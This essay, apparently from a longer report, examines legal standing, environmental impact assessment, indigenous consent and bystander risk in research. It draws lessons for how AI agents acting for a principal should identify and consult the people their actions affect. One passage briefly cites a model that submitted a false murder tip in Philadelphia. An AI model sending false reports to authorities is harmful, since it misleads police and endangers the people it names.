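The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult the government's wildlife officials about projects that could harm listed species. In the 1980s, the government decided that this duty did not cover projects in foreign countries. Conservation groups sued, relying mainly on two members. Joyce Kelly had visited the Nile crocodile's habitat in Egypt and hoped to return and see one. Amy Skilbred had gone to Sri Lanka, where American aid was helping to pay for the Mahaweli development project, and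 hoped to return to see elephants and leopards. When lawyers asked when she would go back, she said she didn't know, because there was a civil war.

The Court accepted that an interest in seeing an animal can support a lawsuit. It ruled against the groups because neither woman had a definite plan to go back, and "some day" intentions do not make an injury imminent. Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed, though he conceded that it might seem trivial to require the women to buy airline tickets before suing.

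The groups also argued that anyone who works with a species should be able to object to a threat to it anywhere in the world. Scalia replied that a keeper of Asian elephants at the Bronx Zoo could then sue over a project in Sri Lanka, which he called "beyond all reason". Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, couldn't see why the distance mattered so much. If the keeper's livelihood depends on a future supply of elephants, losing that supply is a harm wherever it happens.

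Four of the justices also doubted that the remedy would prevent the harm. The United States was paying less than 10 percent of the cost of the Mahaweli project, so the project might well have gone ahead and done as much damage without American money.

Congress had tried to avoid these difficulties by allowing "any person" to sue over violations of the Act. The Court held that this was not enough, because people can enforce a procedure only if it protects a concrete interest of their own. For example, a person living next door to a planned federal facility has such an interest in an environmental impact statement. The Court added in a footnote that this neighbour need not prove that the statement would change the decision. This exception is sensible because a right to be consulted would be of little use if people first had to show that their arguments would win.

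### Which injuries are concrete?

*TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned a credit-reporting company that checked people's names against a government list of suspected terrorists and other criminals. According to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Grokking the Supreme Court's TransUnion Decision*, TransUnion would flag every Joe Smith if one Joe Smith was on the list. A car dealer refused to sell a vehicle to Ramirez, who shared a name with someone on the list. He sued on behalf of all 8,185 people with the same false alert, including himself.

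TransUnion had sent reports containing the alert to other businesses for only 1,853 of the 8,185 people. For the other 6,332, the alert had stayed in the company's own files. The appeals court had let all 8,185 recover damages because each had faced a "material risk of harm" (Goodwin, 2021). The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four and let only the 1,853 recover.

The Court reasoned that a concrete injury must resemble a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised. Telling a business that a customer may be a terrorist resembles defamation, but defamation requires that someone else receive the statement. The Court compared the files that no business received to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer. A serious and imminent risk can justify an order to prevent harm, but the risk alone did not entitle the people in those files to damages. The Federalist Society notes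 that Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, relied on an older understanding in which violating a person's private legal right was itself an injury.

An agent can't copy the Court's division, because it has to decide before anyone can tell who will be in which group. When TransUnion attached the alerts, nobody could tell which 1,853 of the 8,185 people would have a creditor ask for their report, and all of them had the same claim to an accurate file. Similarly, when a model submitted the false murder tip in Philadelphia, nothing available to the model indicated that the tip would go to spam.

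### How long may the chain of causes be?

Many objections depend on a series of events that have not happened yet. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the US government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They feared the government would also intercept their calls to clients and sources. The opinion, as reproduced in Open Casebook, lists five things that would have to happen first. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts, choose this law over its other powers, get approval from a special surveillance court, succeed in intercepting something, and catch a conversation that included the plaintiffs.

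The appeals court had thought an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of interception was enough. The Supreme Court rejected that standard and required an injury to be "certainly impending". If each of five steps has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the end is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

If each of five steps were 95 percent likely, the harm would be about 77 percent likely. A long chain can therefore still lead to a probable harm, so an agent should estimate how likely each step is rather than just count the steps. The plaintiffs in *Clapper* could not easily make such estimates because the surveillance was secret. An agent usually knows more about its own plans than the people it may affect do, so it shouldn't hold their lack of proof against them.

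*Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* also involved a causal chain. The Food and Drug Administration had made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to obtain, for example by reducing the required visits to a doctor from three to one. Doctors and medical associations who opposed abortion sued, although they neither prescribed nor used the drug. They argued that they would eventually lose time and money because of the changes, partly because they would have to treat women with complications. The Court unanimously found this connection too weak. It noted that if such a connection were enough, firefighters could sue whenever a city relaxed its building code. The associations had also spent money opposing the drug, but according to Faegre Drinker, the Court answered that an organisation may not "spend its way into standing".

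The Court was more receptive to a causal chain in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025). The Environmental Protection Agency had approved California regulations that required carmakers to sell more electric vehicles. The regulations applied only to carmakers, but fuel producers sued because drivers of electric cars buy no petrol. California answered that demand for electric cars was rising so fast that carmakers would not change their plans even if the approval were struck down, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Diamond Alternative Energy v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025).

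The producers won by seven votes to two. Pilchen and Bunger (2025), in *Supreme Court Clarifies Standing for Regulatory Challenges*, stress the Court's statement that judges may draw "predictable, commonsense inferences" about how regulated companies will behave. The producers therefore didn't need to prove what each carmaker would do. Skadden's *Supreme Court Rules That Commonsense Economic Principles Can Establish Standing* (2025) points out that the limits remain unclear for businesses further removed from a regulation, which presumably include firms that supply the fuel producers.

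*Diamond* and *Clapper* are consistent if what matters is how predictable each step is. Companies required to sell fewer petrol cars will do so, whereas officials with several surveillance powers could choose any of them. The Supreme Court took the stricter line again in *Trump v. California*, decided on August 24, 2026. The president had ordered officials to compile lists of adult citizens and send them to the states, so far as this was feasible and lawful. Several states said they had to start planning at once. The Court answered that nobody yet knew what the officials would do, and that states could not create an injury by spending money in response to a speculative fear.

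### Harm to somebody, but to nobody in particular

Sometimes an action will almost certainly hurt someone, but nobody can say whom. *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009) concerned rules that exempted small timber sales and similar projects in national forests from public notice, comment and appeal. The environmental groups that sued had a member who used one of the affected sites, but a settlement removed that site from the case. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that the groups should still be allowed to sue. One of them, the Sierra Club, had about 700,000 members, and the government planned thousands of such projects, so some member was bound to lose the use of a place they visited.

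The arithmetic supports Breyer. Suppose each of 700,000 people independently has a one in 100,000 chance of being harmed. On average, seven will be harmed, and the chance that nobody is harmed is less than one in a thousand. The majority accepted that harm to some member might well be likely but still required the groups to name at least one member whom the rules would harm.

The majority's requirement makes some sense for consent, because an agent can't ask a person it can't identify. But harm to that person still counts. The victims of Hansson's leukaemia-causing chemical were real even though nobody could identify them, and an agent that ignored everyone it couldn't identify could easily justify spreading a risk across a large crowd.

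### The zone of interests

A person with a clear injury may still be unable to sue. Under the zone-of-interests test, which the Supreme Court introduced in 1970, the plaintiff's interest must be at least arguably among those that the law in question protects or regulates. Justice Scalia illustrated the test in 1990 with a law that requires an agency to hold formal hearings on the record. If the agency skips the hearings, the company with the contract to transcribe them loses money, but it can't sue to enforce the requirement because the legislature required hearings for the sake of the parties.

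The Court applies this test generously to most challenges against federal agencies, and since 2014 it has treated the test as a matter of interpreting the particular law, separate from the constitutional requirements. The test may be the most useful part of standing law for an agent. The cooperative's current intercom supplier will lose income if the building installs a face-recognition camera, and that loss is concrete, personal and easy to trace. If the camera also breaks a privacy law, the supplier would benefit from someone enforcing it, but that law exists to protect the people whose faces the camera scans. The supplier would have a stronger claim if the installation broke a promise in its own contract.

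So an agent should check whether the reason an action needs permission applies to each objector. Otherwise it may treat a competitor's complaint about privacy as if it came from a resident.

### Candidates and ballrooms

In two 2026 cases, the Supreme Court had to decide whether a person's special connection to a subject gives them a personal stake in a concern that others share. In *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections*, a congressman challenged a state law under which officials count postal ballots that arrive up to two weeks after election day. Lower courts had dismissed his case because he couldn't show that the late ballots were likely to hurt him. The Supreme Court held that a candidate may challenge the rules for counting votes in his own election, whether or not they reduce his chances of winning. It considered a candidate's interest in an accurate count different in kind from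 that of voters.

The Court's reasoning was partly practical. If candidates had to prove that a rule would make them lose, they could often prove this only just before the election or afterwards, when a court can do the most damage by changing the rules. Judges would also have to forecast elections. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that everyone governed by a law suffers in the same way when officials depart from it, according to *Court holds that all candidates can challenge rules governing vote counting* (Lee, 2026).

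The other case concerned the White House, where by December 2025 the government had demolished the East Wing and was replacing it with a new building that included a ballroom. The National Trust for Historic Preservation sued on behalf of Alison Hoagland, an architectural historian who visits the neighbourhood about once a month. In *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026), a five-justice majority of the Supreme Court let construction continue while the case proceeds, because the Trust probably lacks standing. The majority treated Hoagland's complaint as distaste for the design, and held that neither strong feelings nor expertise turns distaste into an injury.

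Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, thought the construction was probably unlawful and that Hoagland had a personal stake in it. The majority had distinguished an earlier case in which people could sue over a polluted river because they had fished and swum there. Roberts replied that the main way to enjoy a historic building is to look at it. He complained that wanting to look at a crocodile could now be enough to answer Scalia's question when wanting to look at the White House could not. The law professor Steve Vladeck points out that the Court can't simply have become more hostile to standing, since most of the same justices decided *Bost* in the same term.

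Roberts seems to have the stronger argument about the precedents. For an agent, though, *Bost* is the more helpful ruling because it shows the advantage of relying on a person's role. An agent can usually find out who owns a wall or rents a flat, which is much easier than predicting how badly each person will fare.

### England and the European Union

English courts use a looser test. Anyone who wants a judge to review a public decision needs a "sufficient interest" in the matter, which judges consider together with the importance of the issue, the strength of the case and whether anyone else is likely to bring it. In 1994, the World Development Movement, a campaign group, challenged British aid for the Pergau dam in Malaysia. The court heard the case without requiring any member to show plans to visit the river, and found the aid unlawful. The American groups in *Lujan* had also objected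 to aid for projects abroad, but the Supreme Court ruled that they could not sue and did not decide whether the government had broken the law.

The courts of the European Union are much stricter towards private parties who challenge most general EU measures directly. Unless a measure is addressed to them, they must usually show that it is of direct and "individual concern" to them. Under *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), a measure is of individual concern to them only if it affects them because of attributes or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else. Plaumann imported clementines, and the challenge failed because anyone could take up that trade. In *Carvalho* (2021), families from several countries argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak to protect them. The Court of Justice dismissed their case because climate change affects everyone in one way or another.

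### Harms that many people share

*Carvalho* illustrates the most serious criticism of strict standing rules, which is that a harm can become harder to challenge as it spreads to more people. In *Standing Doctrine in Environmental Cases Was Always Too Strict* (Dorf on Law, 2026), the law professor Michael Dorf writes that under *Lujan*, someone who cares deeply about polar bears but stays at home could not sue to protect them. A tourist with firm plans to see the bears up close could, even though the visit might disturb the bears and endanger the tourist. Dorf finds this perverse because conservation laws often exist to protect nature from human use.

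Defenders of the rules reply that people should take widely shared complaints to the politicians they elect. *Lujan* adds that if any citizen could sue over any breach of the law, judges would take over the president's job of seeing that officials obey it. *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* also mentions the autonomy of those most directly affected, who may prefer not to sue, or to sue on different grounds. Dorf doubts that looser rules would bring a flood of cases, since Congress can adjust the courts' jurisdiction and almost every other constitutional democracy manages with looser limits.

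American courts allow lawsuits over some widely shared harms. In *Lujan*, the Supreme Court accepted that many people can suffer concrete injuries together, as they do in a mass fraud. Most of the complaints that courts exclude come from people whose only stake is wanting the law obeyed. That is a reasonable limit on lawsuits, as long as people have some other way to be heard.

This proviso often fails when an agent acts for a private principal. Voters who dislike the ballroom can vote against the politicians responsible for it, but a courier whose face the cooperative's camera scans has no vote in the cooperative. Hundreds of couriers and visitors may be in the same position, each with a small complaint and no representative. If the agent dismissed their interest as too general, nobody else would raise it. They can't each have a veto, because unanimity quickly becomes impossible in a large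 group, but their number is a reason for the agent to give the matter more attention.

### What an agent could borrow

Three parts of the test apply fairly well to AI agents. An agent can check whether an action affects someone personally or only offends their views about how others should live. It can also check whether its own action would cause the effect through reasonably predictable steps, and whether the person's answer could change what happens. If no answer could, for example because the law already requires the action, asking for consent would be a pretence, and the agent should give notice instead.

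The last check needs care when someone has a right to refuse. A surgeon has to ask for a patient's consent even when the patient is almost certain to agree. As with the neighbour in the *Lujan* footnote, it is enough that the answer could change the outcome.

Courts also examine standing separately for each claim and each remedy, and an agent whose task has several parts can examine consent the same way. Owning the wall gives the neighbour a say over the drilling but not over the choice of camera software.

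However, standing gives a person the right to be heard, not the right to block an action. If Hoagland had won on standing, the Trust would still have had to show that the construction was unlawful. Losing on standing doesn't make an action permissible either. The majority in the ballroom case expressly left open whether the project was legal, so an agent can't assume it has permission because no one can sue.

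Courts also tend to act late. In March 2026, the Trust asked for an order to stop construction, about three months after the old East Wing had been demolished. People can sometimes get a court order before any damage occurs, but they have to know about the plan, find a lawyer and prove their injury. Third parties affected by an agent's actions often know nothing about its plans, so the agent has to look for them rather than wait for them to come forward.

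Some of the strictness exists only to limit the power of judges. In 1793, the Supreme Court refused to give President George Washington legal advice, and federal courts still don't answer hypothetical questions. They require an imminent injury partly for this reason. An agent has no comparable reason to wait until harm is close, because answers about consent are most useful before it acts, when every question is still hypothetical.

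## How does environmental assessment decide who is heard and who can refuse?

Environmental assessment begins before anyone has a reason to sue. When a public body is considering a project such as a railway or a ski resort, it studies the likely effects, looks for the people who would feel them, and asks for their views. Nearly all of these people are heard but cannot refuse the project. The main exception is indigenous peoples, whose consent some rules require for projects on their land.

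In the United States, the main law is the National Environmental Policy Act, which dates from 1970 and covers projects that the federal government builds, funds or approves. Many other countries have similar laws with much the same steps.

### From screening to decision

The first step is screening, which determines how much study a project needs. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body that advises on the U.S. National Environmental Policy Act, describes the law's three levels of review in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). Officials can skip the study if an action belongs to a category that normally has no significant effect on the environment. They write a short assessment if they expect no significant effect or are unsure. Only actions with significant effects need a full environmental impact statement. In 2014, the Government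 Accountability Office reported the council's estimate that about 95 percent of reviews stopped at the first level and less than 1 percent reached the third.

Officials next choose which effects, places and alternatives to study, a step called scoping. The Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) describes how the US Forest Service did this for a proposed ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State. The Service compared five options, from no resort to one with 16 lifts and 10,500 skiers. It studied water, soil, traffic and 75 animal species, and also looked at the valley below, where private owners would probably build houses and lodges. The resort itself would hardly affect the air, but smoke from wood stoves and fireplaces in the valley could push pollution past the state's limits.

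The Service circulated a draft in 1982 and asked for comments. The state's Department of Game replied that the valley's mule deer herd could shrink by more than half, which would cost local businesses over $3 million a year. The Service estimated a loss of about 15 percent. It kept that estimate in the final statement but also summarised the state's view, because the rules at the time required it to discuss and respond to responsible opposing views. In July 1984, a regional official approved a resort with 16 lifts for 8,200 skiers and told the forest's supervisor to find ways to reduce the harm to the deer and the air.

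### Examining harm without having to avoid it

Four organisations opposed the permit, and a federal appeals court agreed that the Service needed a full plan for protecting the air and the deer before it could go ahead. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that the Act declares ambitious environmental goals but pursues them through a procedural duty to prepare a detailed statement. He wrote that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so the Service could have approved the resort after properly examining its effects, even if the valley lost all its mule deer.

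Stevens also had a practical reason. The county and the state controlled building in the valley, so if the plan had to be finished first, the Service could not have acted until both governments had decided what to do.

The Court still expected the procedure to affect decisions. Officials would notice problems before they had committed money, publication would put pressure on them, and the county would have time to limit wood stoves. But someone who loses badly under the final decision may get nothing from the Act except an explanation, and has to find a right to refuse outside the Act. The Court pointed out that other laws, such as the one protecting endangered species, impose firm limits. An impact statement doesn't override those limits, and it wouldn't entitle a ski company to build on a farmer's field without buying the land.

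### The public concerned

The *Aarhus Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (1998), a treaty that mainly covers Europe and Central Asia, gives a list of rights to "the public concerned". This group includes everyone whom an environmental decision affects or will probably affect, and anyone "having an interest in" it. Environmental organisations that meet national legal requirements automatically count as having an interest.

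Officials must tell the public concerned about a proposal early, through a public notice or individually. They must also give these people free access to the relevant information, including a non-technical summary and an outline of the main alternatives. People must have enough time to prepare and be able to take part "when all options are open". Anyone may then submit comments. Officials must take "due account" of the results, announce the decision promptly and publish their reasons. Members of the public concerned can ask a court or another independent body to review the decision if they have a sufficient interest or the decision impairs one of their rights. None of this depends on citizenship or place of residence.

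The phrase "having an interest in" could cover a very large number of people, the same problem the all-affected principle had. This matters much less here because each extra person receives only information and a chance to comment. Notifying a thousand people unnecessarily wastes some paper, but giving them all a veto would probably stop the project. An agent can therefore inform and consult people widely, provided it is strict about whose refusal it treats as binding.

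Foreigners are easy to overlook because officials don't answer to them. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (1991), known as the Espoo Convention, requires a country to notify another if a listed activity is likely to cause significant harm there. It must do so as early as possible, and no later than it informs its own public. People in the affected areas abroad must get an opportunity to take part equivalent to the one people at home get. The two governments then discuss alternatives, including not going ahead. The country of origin must take due account of the results and give reasons for its decision, but the procedure doesn't let the affected country forbid the project.

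If a country thinks its neighbour has failed to notify it of such a project, it can demand information. If the two still disagree about the likely harm, it can take the question to a commission of experts. If a notified country doesn't reply by the deadline, the other country no longer has to send it further documents or consult it. This rule is reasonable for consultation, since a government could otherwise stall a project by not replying, but it would be unreasonable for consent, since silence isn't agreement.

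### How far down the chain to look

An assessor must also decide which later events count as effects of the project. The Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and wrote a statement of over 3,600 pages. The Board noted that the railway could lead to more drilling in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but it did not fully analyse either.

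A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued. The appeals court ruled for them because the railway's undisputed purpose was to increase oil production, and because the court thought the Board could reject the line over the resulting harm. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0, though only four other justices joined Justice Kavanaugh's opinion.

Kavanaugh held that judges must defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what to study, and that the Act covers the effects of the project itself but not those of separate projects, even foreseeable ones. Distant effects of the project can still count, such as run-off that harms fish many miles downstream or fumes that drift into another region. But a new oil well is a separate project, which in his view breaks the chain of causes. The Board also had no power over wells or refineries. Kavanaugh accepted that the boundary is sometimes unclear,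 and gave the example of houses built next to a ski resort at the same time as the resort.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result on narrower grounds. They would have asked whether the Board could lawfully reject or change the railway because of the effect in question. They concluded that it could not, because the law didn't let it reject a railway over harm the cargo might cause.

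Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven Counties Opinion* (2025) objects that the Court gives little reason for defining causation more narrowly than ordinary injury law does. Under ordinary injury law, a landlord who refuses to repair a tenant's lock may be liable for a later burglary, even though the burglar chose to commit it. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, warn that agencies may divide one project into several small ones whose effects look minor. They also question the Court's assumption that other bodies will review the wells and refineries, since Congress and the agencies may exempt more projects from review.

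That assumption is even weaker for an AI agent acting for a private principal, because there is usually no other body to examine the consequences of its actions. Sotomayor's test would also leave the agent with fewer excuses than it left the Board. An agent can normally respond to any effect it foresees by proposing a different plan or warning its principal, so it can't use a legal limit on its powers as an excuse. If it leaves a building's front door unlocked overnight while the installer changes the intercom, it should consider the risk of burglary. Dividing a project is also more dangerous with agents, since one may order a camera, another book the installer and a third collect the residents' photographs. None of them might notice that together they are setting up a face-recognition system, so the person or program that coordinates them has to assess the whole job.

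*Seven County* mainly limits what courts may order. Kavanaugh noted that good practice may require a government agency to study more than a judge can make it.

### American rules since 2025

For decades, federal agencies followed a common set of regulations that the White House council had issued in 1978 under an order from President Jimmy Carter. President Donald Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025. In February, the council published an interim rule withdrawing its regulations, effective April 11, 2025, and it made the withdrawal final, without changes, on January 8, 2026. It reasoned that it may have no power to bind other agencies without Carter's order.

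The Act is still in force, including amendments from 2023 that generally limit a full statement to 150 pages and two years. The details now come mainly from each agency's own procedures, many of which date from the summer of 2025. The council still advises agencies, and its non-binding guidance of September 2025 tells them to consider only the "proposed action at hand", according to Harvard EELP's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. Kranz and Perls report that the council's earlier guidance urged agencies to seek public comment only when the law requires it, and that the Department of the Interior created a procedure for some energy projects that allows 28 days for a full statement. An American's chance of being heard therefore depends more than before on which agency is deciding.

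### When consultation becomes consent

Many indigenous peoples have lived on their land since before the state that governs it existed, and states have often taken that land without asking. The principle of free, prior and informed consent is a response to this history. It requires that a community be able to decide without pressure, before the project starts, and with the relevant facts.

The Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2007, words its consent provisions in two ways. Article 10 forbids relocating indigenous peoples from their land without their free, prior and informed consent. Article 32, which covers projects affecting their land and resources, requires states to consult them in good faith "in order to obtain" such consent. A state could follow Article 32, fail to get consent and argue that it had done its duty. The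 Declaration also doesn't bind states as a treaty would.

Two months later, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided *Saramaka People v. Suriname*. The Saramaka are descendants of Africans who escaped from slavery and settled in the forest, and the court gave their communal land the same protection as that of indigenous peoples. Suriname had let companies log and mine there. The court held that the state could permit such activities only if it consulted the Saramaka according to their customs, gave them a reasonable share of the benefits and had an independent body assess the effects in advance. For large projects with a major impact on their territory, the state also needed their consent. The size of the impact helped determine whether consent was required, but only because the Saramaka already had a claim to the land.

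Lenders have adopted similar rules. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that lends to private companies, used to require only consultation with indigenous communities. In May 2011, it revised its standards to require consent, a change that Baker (2013), in *IFC Policy and Indigenous Communities*, describes. The result, IFC's *Performance Standard 7* (2012), keeps consultation as the normal requirement and asks for consent in particular circumstances:

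- The project harms land or natural resources that the community traditionally owns or customarily uses.
- The project would relocate the community from such land.
- The project unavoidably has a significant impact on heritage that is essential to the community's identity or its cultural or spiritual life.
- The company wants to make commercial use of the community's cultural heritage, including its traditional knowledge.

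Each of these triggers involves something the community can reasonably call its own. A mine that only raises rents in a nearby town could hurt an indigenous family just as badly without setting off any of them. The list supports the earlier conclusion that a right to refuse comes from an existing claim rather than from the size of an effect. This is also why requiring consent in these cases can be justified even if, as Steel argues, communities have no general veto over medical research near them.

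### Is it a veto?

Governments and companies often deny that this consent is a veto. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on indigenous rights, wrote in 2009 that the Declaration doesn't give indigenous peoples a general veto over every decision that may affect them. In his view, the Declaration makes consent the aim of consultation, and the need for agreement grows with the impact on the community. Supporters of a stronger reading reply that people aren't asking for consent if they will go ahead whatever the answer is.

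Part of the dispute is about whose refusal counts. The Equator Principles' *Evaluating Projects with Affected Indigenous People* (2020), guidance for banks that finance large projects, denies a veto to "individuals or sub-groups" and does not require unanimity. This leaves open whether the community as a whole can refuse. Training material from the IFC also treats the right to consent as collective, but it requires a documented agreement and warns companies to allow time for a decision that the community will consider legitimate. A community can therefore consent over the objections of some of its members, who must then rely on their own leaders to treat them fairly.

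The Equator Principles also recognise that talks may end without agreement. If the project can still go ahead, the community had a strong form of consultation. If the lender must withdraw, the community has a right to refuse, at least over that lender's money, though the company may find another bank. On any natural reading, Article 10 gives a veto, because it rules out relocation without consent. Whether people can refuse therefore depends on the rule and the kind of interference, and an agent should find out what happens after a "no" before telling anyone it is asking for their consent.

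Lenders have seldom shown publicly that they obtained consent. NomoGaia's *Missing PS7* examined the IFC's projects from 2012 to 2020. The IFC had flagged 47 of them for possible effects on indigenous peoples and nominally applied the standard to 29, but it publicly documented only one consent process. There may have been others that it didn't publish, and some of the 29 projects may not have met any of the triggers. Even so, one is very few, and the lender and its client, who both want the project to go ahead, decide together whether the standard applies.

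### Delay and influence

Assessment can be slow. The White House council reported in 2020 that full statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of 4.5 years, and a median of 3.5 years, from the first official notice to the decision. These figures don't measure how much of that time was due to the assessment itself, because large projects also wait for money, land and other permits, and officials may pause a review while the developer changes the design.

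In *Seven County*, Kavanaugh blamed aggressive judges for delays that he called close to Kafkaesque, and complained that opponents had used the Act even against wind and solar farms. The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* replies that he cited no evidence and that research on whether these reviews cause delay has mixed results. The Utah railway supports part of his complaint, because the Board took only 14 months to go from its draft statement to its approval, but the lawsuit then lasted almost three and a half years. Shortening the consultation would not have done much to reduce the time spent in court. Kranz and Perls expect that if agencies cut public comment, projects may take even longer because people will oppose them in court and elsewhere.

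It is harder to tell whether comments change anything. The council's withdrawal of its own regulations is discouraging, because none of the roughly 108,385 submissions altered its conclusion. About 90,123 of them were form letters from organised campaigns, and only about 457 were unique comments. But the council was deciding whether it had the legal power to issue binding rules, and letters about the value of clean rivers were unlikely to settle that. It had also set the withdrawal to take effect 15 days after comments closed, which some commenters said made the comment process meaningless.

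Comments on other federal rules have had more effect. Jason Yackee and Susan Yackee studied about thirty such rules in 2006 and found that agencies tended to change them in the direction that businesses asked for, with no similar effect for other commenters. Businesses can pay specialists to write detailed comments. An open invitation to the public mostly reaches people who are already organised, so a consultation about a building's new camera is unlikely to hear from a courier who passes it every morning.

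### Matching the effort to the action

Screening is the most useful part of this procedure for an AI agent to adopt. The agent can't investigate the effects of every email, and most of its actions don't require it to. Its developer could list routine actions that normally affect nobody outside the task, such as booking a meeting room, and let the agent do those straight away. When the agent is unsure, it could spend a minute checking who else might be involved. It would reserve a full search and consultation for actions like installing a face-recognition camera.

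Environmental screening identifies significant effects, but people can have a right to refuse even a trivial one. A neighbour can refuse to let someone make a small hole in their wall, although the hole would never need an impact statement. The agent should therefore first check whether an action would interfere, even slightly, with anyone's body, property, private information or contract. It should then use the size of the remaining effects to decide how widely to consult. The developer also has to review the list of routine actions for their combined effect across all copies of the agent, because small effects add up.

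An agent should also look for affected people while it can still change the plan. For the cooperative, this means before it orders the camera, while it can still choose a keypad or a camera without face recognition. It could write to the residents and the neighbour individually and put a notice on the door for couriers and visitors. The people it finds may know things it can't look up, just as the Department of Game knew about the deer. A resident might explain that her sister is hiding from a violent husband and would stop visiting if the building recorded her face.

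The Espoo Convention's rule about silence works well for people the agent only has to consult. The agent can set a reasonable deadline and go ahead if nobody answers. But it can't go ahead with the wall just because the neighbour hasn't answered.

After deciding, the agent should tell the people who replied what it changed and why it rejected their other suggestions. The length of its answer would be weak evidence that it had considered their replies. A 3,600-page statement showed effort when officials had to write it, but an agent could produce one quickly without reconsidering anything. People outside the cooperative also can't rely on the agent to judge whether it listened to them, because it works for the cooperative. Under the Aarhus Convention, people who doubt that officials listened can complain to an independent body, and people who receive a letter from an agent would need something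 similar.

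## When may researchers put bystanders at risk without asking them?

Medical research, unlike the work of AI agents, has an outside committee that can reject a plan before anyone carries it out. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most medical studies on people. It checks that the risks are reasonable, that participants know what they are agreeing to, and that they can leave at any time. None of these protections automatically covers bystanders, the people a study puts at risk even though they do not take part in it.

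### A gap in the American rules

OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), a summary of a federal workshop, gives the example of a university that fits some dormitory rooms with showers and toilets that run on recycled water. The students who live in these rooms consent, receive compensation, and learn not to drink the water or brush their teeth with it. A friend who stays the night may not hear about any of this.

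American rules treat someone as a participant if researchers collect information by interacting with them or use private information that identifies them. The friend fits neither description. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), a report from the committee that advises the US health secretary on research, identifies only two provisions that cover anyone else. Researchers must report unanticipated problems involving risks to participants "or others", and IRBs must consider the fetus when a pregnant woman takes part. As Steel notes, the rules set no specific limit on a study's risks to bystanders.

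Many IRBs consider bystanders anyway, and the government has accepted some responsibility for them. In the Tuskegee study, government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Starting in 1975, the government compensated 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught the disease from these men.

SACHRP recommended that IRBs look for risks to bystanders and try to reduce them. It proposed judging each risk by how likely the harm is (probability), how serious it would be (magnitude), whether the researchers could have predicted it (foreseeability), and how directly it follows from the study (causal proximity). Foreseeability differs from probability because researchers can foresee some very unlikely accidents, and a harm that nobody had reason to expect may turn out to be common.

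Suppose researchers infect a participant, who passes the infection to a sister at home. The sister's illness is serious, foreseeable, reasonably likely and a direct result of the study. If her doctor gives her an unusual drug and she has a rare reaction to it, SACHRP would not count the reaction, because it comes from the drug.

The committee applies causal proximity strictly. If half the participants in a surgical trial will recover slowly, their families will probably suffer, but SACHRP does not count this harm because it depends on each family's circumstances. That may be sensible for a busy IRB, but it seems too strict for an AI agent, which can easily ask who will look after the children when it arranges someone's operation.

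SACHRP would not have IRBs review what researchers call minimal risks to bystanders, which are no greater than the risks of daily life. Above that level, it is most concerned about people who do not know about a risk and cannot protect themselves, such as the sexual partner of someone testing a new barrier contraceptive. It also accepts that telling bystanders about a small risk may not be feasible, or may harm a participant.

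Asking for consent also warns people of a danger, so it makes sense to be concerned about those who do not know about it. A visitor who knows about the recycled water can use bottled water, even if they cannot stop the experiment. Seema Shah, a lawyer and ethicist, told the OHRP workshop that unusual risks deserve particular caution for this reason. People know to look out for cars, but someone who has never been to a place with the Zika virus will not know how to avoid it.

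### Near-zero, minimal or reasonable risk

In 2017, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) consulted a panel about whether to fund a Zika challenge trial, in which researchers would deliberately infect healthy volunteers to study the disease or test a vaccine. The panel thought the known risks to volunteers were similar to those of an early drug trial, and acceptable if they consented. Zika is usually mild and spread by mosquitoes, but it can also pass between sexual partners and can cause severe brain damage in a fetus. The risk to bystanders was the harder problem, because nobody knew how long a volunteer could remain infectious.

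The panel concluded that the risk to bystanders had to be near zero, because bystanders generally can't know about it, protect themselves or consent. The Zika trial could not meet that standard. Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, who had served on the panel, point out in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018) that existing regulation deals poorly both with bystanders and with studies whose value to society depends on context. The trial's value was doubtful because the sponsors did not plan to wait for its results before moving on. The panel advised NIH not to go ahead with the trial for the time being.

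Researchers can often reduce the risk to bystanders to nearly zero by isolating volunteers until they are no longer infectious. As *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* notes, isolation is a significant burden on the volunteers, but they can at least agree to it. A strict limit on bystander risk may also lead to deaths elsewhere. Jonathan Herington, a philosopher, pointed out at the workshop that cancelling a challenge trial might increase the danger to people who already live with the disease.

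Holly Fernandez Lynch, another member of the panel, later argued that bystanders don't need this much protection. An IRB can let researchers enrol people without their consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk. A near-zero limit would therefore protect bystanders more than participants who never agreed to take part. She concluded that if we model bystanders on these participants, the limit for both should be minimal risk.

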